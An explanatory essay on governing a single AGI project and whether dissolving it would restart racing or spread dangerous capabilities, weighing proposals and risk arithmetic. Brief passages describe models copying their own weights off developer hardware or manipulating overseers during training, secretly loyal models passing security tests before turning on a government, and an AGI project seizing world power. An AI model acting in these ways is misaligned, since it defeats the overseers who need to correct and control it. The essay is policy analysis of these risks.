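# Would dissolving a successful AGI project restart the race or spread dangerous capabilities?

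## What a single AGI project is and what dissolving it could mean

A single AGI project is a proposed national or international body with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its supporters want one developer rather than many so that nobody has to race and dangerous capabilities do not spread. No government has set up such a body, but several people have drafted designs. If the project succeeded, any good reasons for creating the monopoly might be equally good reasons never to end it. Whether they are depends partly on what "ending it" means, because the phrase covers some very different acts.

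### Some terms

AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AGI can also do AI research. They call a rapid transition an intelligence explosion.

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards. Training and running a model both require compute, meaning chips and the processing they do. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and governments can set legal limits in the same unit.

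### Who has proposed a single project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most sweeping design, and one of the earliest, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would run the only facility permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute limit, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested figure, and would require cloud providers to enforce the ban. They chose compute because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that inspectors can find. They conceded that the limit would have to fall over time, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They expressly left aside whether states would agree to the ban. The consortium would work on safer designs before more capable ones and share the benefits among its members. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and presents it as the alternative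 to a race between corporations.

An American proposal from the following year aims instead to win a race. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission, which reports to Congress on trade and security relations with China, specifies long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top priority rating in the defence supply system. Neither step bans anybody else from building AGI, so the programme would become a single project only if it absorbed the other American developers or deprived them of resources.

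That could happen without a formal ban. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. A government that took most of the chips for its own project would have a monopoly in practice, though lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether centralizing is wise. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for taking the industry out of private ownership, but that alone would not create a single project, because a state could own several laboratories and let them compete.

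The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues that Intelsat is a closer fit than the Manhattan Project (military) or the physics laboratory CERN (scientific) because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

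MacAskill's project would develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilizing uses of it. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes. The other eight founders would share 15%, all countries that follow the rules would share 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, which gives some idea of how much the industry advanced in just over two years.

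Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could take them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill counts releasing a model's weights and passing the intellectual property to private companies among the major decisions, and both would disperse what the project has built. The United States could not release the weights alone, but it could block any release, because no coalition could reach two thirds of the votes without it. MacAskill describes the whole arrangement as interim, with a permanent one to be settled at a later date. He also describes his specifics as "almost certainly off-base", and Forethought presents the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

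These people do not all mean the same thing by AGI. MacAskill requires a system that does nearly every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts do, which he notes is a much higher bar than some people set. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission means systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. A project could therefore succeed by one definition years before it did by another, so the timing of any obligation to dissolve on success would depend on the definition used. MacAskill's draft treaty provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when AGI has been achieved.

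### Why centralize

Supporters of a single project want to prevent three harms. One is racing, in which developers cut safety or caution in order to be first. Hausenloy and colleagues attribute this to a "safety tax". Careful designs take longer to build and perform worse, so in a competitive market the less careful product wins. The pressure is stronger between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government that expects superintelligence to decide the military balance will build it before adequate controls exist, and that a rival about to lose might attack the leader's data centres. MacAskill thinks a monopoly would mostly provide more time, and that even being able to pause for a few months at a stretch during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

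Another is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors through release, theft or independent development. The standard example is a model that helps someone design a new biological weapon. Theft is a serious possibility because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced thieves, including foreign states. One heavily guarded project gives thieves fewer targets than five companies do.

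The last is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system they have built. This can happen before a public release. Hastings-Woodhouse describes models that copy their own weights off the developer's hardware, or manipulate their overseers, while still in training. A monopoly does nothing directly to solve this problem, but it removes one motive for ignoring it and leaves the developer free to stop if the evidence looks bad.

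How much of this a single project could deliver depends on how far its monopoly extends. An American project would end racing among American companies but might well intensify racing with China. MacAskill admits that a coalition of democracies has a similar weakness, because it is less likely to include China than a United Nations project would be, and China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. He proposes offering outsiders a share of the profits and cheap, restricted use of the models in exchange for staying out of the race. Critics add that centralizing is itself harmful because it concentrates power in whoever runs the project.

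### Where things stand, and what success would mean

At present several companies share the frontier, so there is no monopoly to dissolve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model capability in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The ranking also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% to 61.2% on a software engineering test, while Gemini leads 53.9% to 51.4% on a business workflow test.

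Nobody has AGI in the sense used here. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. One organization's office work is a narrow sample, but a system that could do nearly all cognitive work would pass such a test easily.

"Success" here means that the project has AGI it can control and a large lead over everyone else. If the project cannot control its AGI, the sensible course is to shut the system down, so there is little need to ask whether to share it. If the lead is small, others will soon have AGI whatever the project does, so dissolving the project changes little.

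A project can have a large lead without having a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead that would let it dominate all others. Katzke and Futerman set demanding conditions for a decisive military advantage. The new AI would have to bring a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. A successful project might never gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might gain one quickly. Forethought's series considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

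### What there is to disperse

A successful project would hold at least five things that it could give up, and it could give up some while keeping others.

The weights are the easiest part of the project to hand over, and also the hardest to take back. A copy gives its holder the finished capability at once, and the original owner still has the weights. Research knowledge, meaning the methods and the record of what failed, takes longer to use but stays useful longer, because it lets the recipient build the next model as well as run this one. It includes even safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that publishing methods for getting the same ability out of a smaller, safer model could make the largest models much more powerful.

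Compute is different because chips that go to one successor are not available to another, and inspectors can count them. How the chips are divided would therefore strongly influence which successors could train new models and which could only run old ones.

Staff have know-how that nobody has written down. The MAGIC proposal would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements, on pain of prison, and with clauses that forbid similar work after they leave. Somebody would have to decide whether those clauses still apply after the project is dissolved. If they lapse, rival laboratories could gain experienced teams even if the project released no documents.

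Legal authority is the power to ban others from training large models and to license exceptions. It is important despite being last on the list. If a government broke up the project but kept the ban, the successors could use the existing AGI but not race to build a better one. The government could also keep the project whole and lift the ban, which would end the legal monopoly without releasing anything.

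### Forms of dissolution

Splitting the project into rival developers follows the pattern of an antitrust case. Each successor gets a copy of the weights, some of the staff and some of the compute. Because they start from similar positions and compete for the same customers, a race is likely. Misuse is a lesser worry at first, though thieves could now steal the weights from any of several developers.

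Publishing the weights produces an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to trace. Publishing the weights of an AGI would make its capabilities available to criminals as well as businesses, and would give every well-funded laboratory the same starting point.

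Giving copies to governments keeps the number of holders small. But those holders have armies, intelligence services and reason to fear one another, so a race in military uses is a real possibility. Each additional copy could also be stolen or abused.

Selling access is the mildest form of dissolution and hardly counts as one, because customers send requests to a model whose weights stay with the project. The seller can vet customers and cut them off. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI already limits its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. Selling access can still spread capabilities, because a customer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a new one on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models.

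Transferring the project to a new body, such as from one government to an international organization, changes who holds the monopoly but does not end it. This is the purest case of a handover, which is the transfer of the project's powers to other institutions. A handover may happen with or without a break-up.

Closing the project and deleting the weights may not be the safest course, even though it appears to be. Deletion removes the finished system if no copy has leaked, but the researchers still know how they built it, and everyone else knows that it can be built.

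The table sorts the six forms by their main danger, on the assumption that the ban on outside training ends in every case except the sale of access and the transfer to a new body. The entries are inferences from how each form would work, since there is no case to observe.

| Form of dissolution | What others gain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into rival developers | Weights, staff and compute, for a few successors | Race |
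| Publishing the weights | The full model, for anyone with enough chips | Both race and misuse |
| Giving copies to governments | The full model, for a limited number of states | Both race and misuse |
| Selling access | Use of the model, on the seller's terms | Misuse |
| Transferring to a new body | Control of the whole project, for one new owner | Neither, if nothing leaks on the way |
| Closing and deleting | Freedom to rebuild, with former staff to hire | Race |

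If the ban stayed in force, the risk of a race would fall in every row where it appears, but published weights would remain just as open to misuse. Much of the disagreement about dissolution is about whether anyone could maintain the ban once the project that justified it was gone.

### Four positions

Some would keep the monopoly because they believe racing and proliferation would return as soon as it ended. Others would disperse the project's powers because they consider a lasting monopoly on AGI more dangerous than the risks it prevents. A third group would release the capability in stages, widening access only as tested defences are put in place. The last proposal is to give up everything except the safety functions, leaving a body that monitors AI development and enforces limits on it but no longer builds or sells AGI.

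## The case against dissolving: the danger would return

The case for keeping the monopoly starts from the reasons for creating it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments were right to create a single project, because several developers would race and because some of the many holders of a dangerous capability would misuse it.
2. The project's success changes neither of these facts.
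3. Dissolving the project brings back several developers, or many holders, or both.
4. So dissolving the project brings back the danger.

The premises imply that a danger would return. To conclude that the project should never dissolve, one must also believe that this danger is worse than a permanent monopoly on AGI. The premise that success changes nothing is the weakest of the three, because a project with AGI would have tools that nobody had when it began.

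### Racing and misuse are separate dangers

The argument has to be made separately for each danger, because some forms of dissolution bring mainly one. Splitting the project into three well-guarded companies, for instance, would mainly risk restarting the race, so someone who worries only about misuse has little reason to oppose it.

A race needs only two developers. It might also be more dangerous after the project succeeds than before, because the successors would start with AGI and could use it for AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Developers would then have about a tenth of the time to notice and correct a mistake. This argument assumes that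 the successors would want to race, and they might not.

Misuse depends much more on how many people hold the capability and who they are. It is much less likely when three companies with good security hold the capability than when everyone with an internet connection does.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general support for both worries is a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

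Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in 1933 that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the method secret, but any science student could soon have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possessing them after a few cities had burned.

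Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He means that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

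Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. Type-1, which corresponds to the worry about misuse, is the glass-and-battery case, where destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment. If the figure is exactly one in a million, a random group of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a group of ten million would include about ten. So the hypothesis is a much stronger reason against publishing a dangerous model's weights than against sharing them with a few vetted organizations.

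The worry about racing falls under Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, in which only powerful actors can devastate civilization, but they have incentives to do so. Two nuclear powers would have such incentives if whichever struck first could disarm the other. Bostrom also includes the race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

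The remaining types fit this argument less well. In Type-2b, many people each do slight harm and the total is devastating, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated, well-meaning developers would accept by mistake. A monopoly would not rule this out, because the project itself could make the mistake. But Bostrom observes that a cautious first developer helps only if incautious ones don't rush in afterward, which gives a careful project a reason not to hand its work to careless successors.

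Dissolution could be hard to reverse even if no weights leaked, because governments would have to assemble the treaties, inspectors and political support for a single project a second time. Bostrom's discussion of timing suggests that relying on governments to centralize again if things went badly would be a poor plan. International agreements can take decades to negotiate, whereas the time between noticing a vulnerability and needing protection from it might be very short. If someone worked out how to turn a published result into a weapon, it could be hours or days.

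The vulnerable world hypothesis is weaker support for an AGI monopoly than it may seem. Bostrom treats it as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes two remedies, very effective preventive policing and strong global governance, but gives no overall verdict on whether the world should adopt them. Neither requires one body to be the only developer of AGI. An authority could forbid dangerous training runs and inspect data centres without owning any model, so the hypothesis is a better reason to keep the project's legal powers than to keep its weights private for ever.

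### The project as a singleton

A singleton could end a race for good. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic would be one kind of singleton, and a world dictatorship another.

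Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AGI project could become a world government, which it presents as a possibility worth planning for. Whoever governs the project decides what its AGI should obey. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project quickly gains superintelligence while nobody else has it, and can then disarm other states or sabotage their attempts to catch up. The project might still give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. Forethought notes that other countries might prevent this outcome by credibly threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

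The strength of the racing argument depends on whether the project would become a singleton. If it did, it could hold off rivals indefinitely, so dissolving it would create a race that would not otherwise happen. If it did not, rivals would probably build AGI eventually whether or not the project dissolved. Keeping the monopoly would then only delay the race, though the delay may be very valuable.

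Bostrom sees large drawbacks too. If one state adopts ruinous policies, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton has none of these correctives, and with good enough surveillance it might also be "perpetually stable". But a singleton could enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and leave many independent groups to pursue their own aims. It might let several companies develop AGI and only stop them from racing.

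### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the misuse argument to AI. They propose that states keep advanced AI from terrorists as they do materials for weapons of mass destruction. States would track high-end chips to stop smuggling. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft, train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive capabilities. The proposal most relevant to dissolution is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They write that such weights, once public, are "irreversibly proliferated".

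They also give a rule for deciding when to spread a technology with both civilian and military uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, states should let it spread widely. If it helps attackers more, states should limit it when the harm could be catastrophic, but the question is debatable when the harm would be local. They believe that AI helps attackers more in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. This is an empirical claim that could be wrong or stop being true.

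Hendrycks and colleagues, however, explicitly reject what they call the "Monopoly Strategy". They think China would not wait while an American project pursued superintelligence, and that satellites could easily find the project's data centre, which would be vulnerable to attack. They want several responsible states to have the most dangerous models, and terrorists and rogue states to have none. They also think no developer can realistically keep its weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services without crippling itself. So they accept the misuse argument against publishing the weights, but not against sharing them among responsible governments.

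### The value of waiting

The best argument for at least delaying dissolution is probably that a project can later reverse a decision not to publish, but it can't undo publication. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose the project is deciding whether to publish its weights, and there are two periods of perhaps five years each. If society's defences against misuse are good enough, publication brings a benefit of 100 in each period. If they are not, publication causes a catastrophe worth −500. Keeping the weights private is worth 0. There is an 80% chance that the defences are good enough. If the project waits one period, tests will show whether they are, and it can publish then if so.

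| Choice | If defences are good enough (80%) | If they are not (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 200 | −500 | 60 |
| Wait, test, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to publish is better than publishing now, because the project gives up an expected benefit of 80 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 100. Never publishing is the worst of the three choices on the same numbers, so the argument for waiting does not support keeping the monopoly permanently.

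The result also depends on the tests being informative. If they weren't, the project would face the same gamble in the second period with half as much time to benefit, and publishing then would be worth −20. Never publishing would be worth 0, and publishing at the start would have been worth more than that. A delay can also help by giving people time to build defences. Bostrom points out that even a month could matter if a technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences are in place.

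The argument for waiting also requires the decision to be irreversible. If the project sold access instead, it could cut customers off at the first sign of trouble. If this reduced the loss from −500 to −100 and left the benefits the same, selling access immediately would be worth 140, compared with 80 from waiting.

In the example so far, the project publishes if the tests go well. Now suppose there is some chance, q, that the people in charge use the waiting period to make their control permanent and never publish, whatever the tests show. If the only loss is the benefit of publication, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − q) and remains the better choice as long as q is below 25%.

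But permanent, unaccountable control of AGI could itself be a catastrophe. If it is as bad as the catastrophe from misuse, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − q) − 500 × q, where q is the chance of entrenchment. If q is 10%, waiting is worth 22, far below the 60 from publishing now. The two options are equal when q is about 3.4%. A fairly small chance of entrenchment reverses the result because both options now carry a risk of irreversible harm.

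A single delay might pass this test even if a series of delays would not. If the chance of entrenchment is 3% a year, the cumulative chance over ten years is about 26%. Bostrom touches on how easily one delay leads to another. He imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear explosion has a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would presumably want the world to wait, and he adds in a note, "And if 10 years, why not permanently".

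### Who wants the monopoly to last

Bostrom, MacAskill, and Hendrycks and colleagues each supply part of the case against dissolving, but none of them defends an indefinite AGI monopoly in these works. MacAskill comes closest to wanting a monopoly of any length, asking for "at least a short-term monopoly". His draft treaty, published by Forethought, requires members to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but they could decide to continue the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a standoff between rival states, but they do not want even that to last for decades. They hope it will give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with an agreement to share the benefits.

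Forethought also supports a time limit because designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people will do it much better after more thought and with AGI to help them. That reason conflicts with the premise that success changes nothing. The indefinite version of the argument combines this premise, which MacAskill does not seem to hold, with his reasons for centralizing.

### What success could change

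Better defences are the most obvious possibility. As Bostrom notes, a vulnerability can close, and it does so when protection becomes reasonably affordable. A project with AGI could work on vaccines, disease monitoring and secure software before it released anything that helped attackers. If that succeeded, the misuse argument would be much weaker. But some technologies may never have an adequate defence. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American missile defence programme of the Cold War, which cost a great deal and never produced a reliable shield. Defences also have to be put in place after they are invented. Many power and water systems run software that operators have not updated for years, and an AGI that finds every flaw does not help much if nobody can install the repairs.

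The effect of solving alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, is harder to judge. If the project found a cheap and reliable method and published it, successors would have less to gain by skimping on safety, and a race would be less likely to end in losing control of AI. But the solution might not last. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling a fast-changing population of AI researchers takes a continuing process rather than a single fix. Alignment also does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a model that does what its holder wants is just as useful to a terrorist.

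MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, sets a higher standard. It counts a model as safe only if it cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, and as secure only if nobody could steal it or realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A project that met this standard would have removed much of the reason for not publishing its weights. That reason still holds for now because no known technique makes a published model so resistant to alteration, but the project could try to develop one.

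New methods of verification could weaken the argument that dissolving the project would restart the race, since developers race partly because they cannot check what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's code and data centre and report only whether the rival was keeping to an agreement. A human inspector could not so easily forget any secrets he had seen. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralized project set up a dedicated team to develop verification technology. If that team succeeded, several developers could hold AGI under limits that each could check, without necessarily racing again. But verification would do nothing about weights that were already public.

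## The case for dissolving: a lasting monopoly is the greater danger

People who want the monopoly to end generally accept that racing and misuse are real dangers, but they think permanent control of AGI by one organization is worse. They worry that somebody could use the project to take power, or that well-meaning people could get something important wrong and nobody else could stop them.

Even if the project always behaved well, everyone else would still depend on its goodwill. Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers count such dependence as a loss of freedom in itself.

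### What a single project removes

The most careful analysis is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), a research note for Forethought. Hadshar and Davidson compare one project in the United States and its allies with several, while China pursues AGI separately in both cases. The note is about whether to create a single project, but much of the analysis is also relevant to whether to end one.

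With no Western competitors, a single project would have more resources than any one of several developers, and it would lack the outsiders best placed to catch it doing wrong. A rival laboratory has the expertise to tell whether someone has tampered with a model, which a journalist or a member of Congress may not, and it gains from exposing the problem. Competition also gives developers more reason to prove that their models serve the customer rather than the developer.

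A monopolist would also probably sell less. Competing companies release better products sooner and at lower prices because they would otherwise lose customers, but a monopolist can keep its best model to itself. Hadshar and Davidson think withholding it would greatly weaken everyone outside the project, because they would lack AI far more capable than today's chatbots.

The project would also be closer to the US government, which has limited attention and so would involve itself more deeply with one project than with each of five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

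A well-designed project could limit all of this. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. Its charter could require it to publish its risk assessments and forbid it to lobby or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson like these ideas but think they are less robust than competition because they are "easier to go back on". A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good products, but a monopoly can break its charter without losing anything unless somebody else is strong enough to enforce it. A project with AGI might be stronger than anyone who tried.

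They say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong for several reasons, including that only a centralized project may be able to protect its weights and that regulation may fail to restrain racing between Western companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might reasonably prefer one cautious developer.

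The balance changes once a project has succeeded. Some of the project's costs come from founding it, which might prompt China to speed up or try harder to steal the weights. By the time the project has AGI, China has already reacted. The worry about concentrated power gets stronger, because the project now has the capability that prompted it. But creating new competitors is harder than keeping existing ones. A government would have to create them out of the monopoly, and it could reverse the break-up until they were established.

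### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and it fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this might happen.

The most open way is for a head of state or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He would then no longer need anyone's support.

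A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve everybody. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and turn on the government only after the army depended on them. If the model helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Exclusive access is the remaining route. Senior people in the project or the government could keep the best models for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to take over.

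Hadshar and Davidson think the lack of rivals makes a secret loyalty easier to hide and exclusive access easier to keep. The number of developers matters less for replacing soldiers with obedient machines, because a government could buy the machines from several competing companies, although one of them might refuse or raise the alarm.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing advanced capabilities among several parties, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single project could adopt the audits without dissolving. Splitting the project would not remove an existing secret loyalty, because each successor would start with a copy of the same weights. Auditors would have to find it before the split, or the successors would have to train models from scratch.

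These routes are inferences about systems that do not exist yet, and nobody has staged such a coup. They show how one could happen but not how likely it is.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The project's leaders could be honest and still wrong. They would have to decide which requests the AGI refuses, how it handles moral and political disagreement, and what it tells a government that asks for advice. If most of the world relied on one model, a bias in it would affect all those people at once, and they would have no equally capable model to compare it with. Hadshar and Davidson add that when only a few people have power, humanity is less likely to reflect collectively and to explore many kinds of future.

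Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related argument about authorities in general, warning in *d/acc* (2025) that "the center is often itself the source of risk." He gives examples from Covid, saying that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash.

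The origin of the pandemic is disputed, and Buterin says only "may", so that example is weaker. The WHO example fits best, because a central authority held on to a mistaken view that many others relied on. But scientists outside the WHO could still publish evidence against that view, and the WHO eventually changed its position. A project with the only AGI would face weaker critics, because they would have much worse tools for checking its work.

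Having several developers helps only with mistakes that people can notice and undo. Customers can switch to another developer if one's model gives poor moral advice, but if a developer publishes a method for making a pandemic virus, the others can't withdraw it. So the argument from error is a good reason to spread decisions about values and policy, but a much weaker one for spreading capabilities that could cause irreversible harm.

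### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance that somebody irreversibly abuses the monopoly is 1% each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of 50 years without such abuse is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the chance of abuse at some point in that time is about 39%.

Suppose that dispersing the project's powers risks catastrophe only during the transition. The table shows how long the monopoly could last before its cumulative risk matched the risk of dispersing.

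| One-off risk from dispersal | Years of monopoly with the same total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 22.2 |
| 30% | 35.5 |

On these numbers, dispersal could be quite dangerous and still be safer than a monopoly that lasted for generations. But the comparison depends on some large assumptions.

This comparison treats the two outcomes as equally bad and equally permanent. If people could overthrow an abusive project after ten years but could never recover from an engineered pandemic, a 39% chance of the abusive project might be preferable to a 10% chance of the pandemic.

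It also assumes the yearly risk stays the same. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year as the project's institutions matured, the total risk over 50 years would be only about 9.5%. But the yearly risk could also rise as the project became more powerful and everyone else lost the means to resist it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the risk from dispersal ends with the transition. Published weights stay public and successors can keep racing, so dispersal may also carry a yearly risk. With a 10% transition risk followed by 0.5% a year, the total over 50 years is about 30%. At roughly 0.8% a year, the total matches the monopoly's 39%. Compounding therefore doesn't favour either side by itself. Over a long enough period, the comparison depends mostly on which arrangement has the lower yearly risk, and nobody has a good estimate for either.

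In the example, the project might still do better to wait before dissolving. Five more years of monopoly would add a risk of about 4.9%. If the project used the time to cut the transition risk from 10% to 3%, the total would be about 7.8%, which is lower than if it dissolved immediately. Waiting helps only if the project dissolves after the five years, and its leaders would have an interest in finding reasons to continue.

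### Defence without a central authority

Buterin answers the worry about misuse by proposing to make attacks harder. He calls his approach "d/acc", which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't require people to give more power to a central authority.

He illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus within days of its sequencing, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most buildings already filter their air. Only 60% of people need to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, so nobody needs the power to lock down a city. The scenario isn't evidence, but it shows what he means by defence that works without anyone in charge.

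Buterin thinks dispersal is unsafe without such defences. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and taking permanent control. A careless dissolution could therefore end in another monopoly, perhaps run by worse people.

The objection he finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time to build defences. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the world also needs a way to slow dangerous development. He first suggests legal liability for harm, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would fit industrial AI chips with a component that shuts them down unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The aim would be to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or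 two. Each approval would cover every device or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

Any one of the three bodies could still halt most of the world's AI, but this central power is much narrower than a monopoly on AGI. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Many owners and closed weights

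Power over AGI can be shared without sharing the model itself. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. Investors would get profits and votes without getting the model's weights.

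Bostrom compares open investment with a nationalized American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a nationalized project in which every American has an equal stake. By this measure, open investment is somewhat more equal but still extremely unequal.

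He also hopes it would make a seizure of power less likely, because the company and the government could each check the other. The government could forbid an unsafe release. Property law would protect the company, as would wealthy and influential shareholders who would lose money if the government took it over. For extra protection, the company could put data centres abroad, or give a group of countries cryptographic keys that let two thirds of them shut its data centres down.

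Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and he suggests that the 1,000-vote class could go to founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

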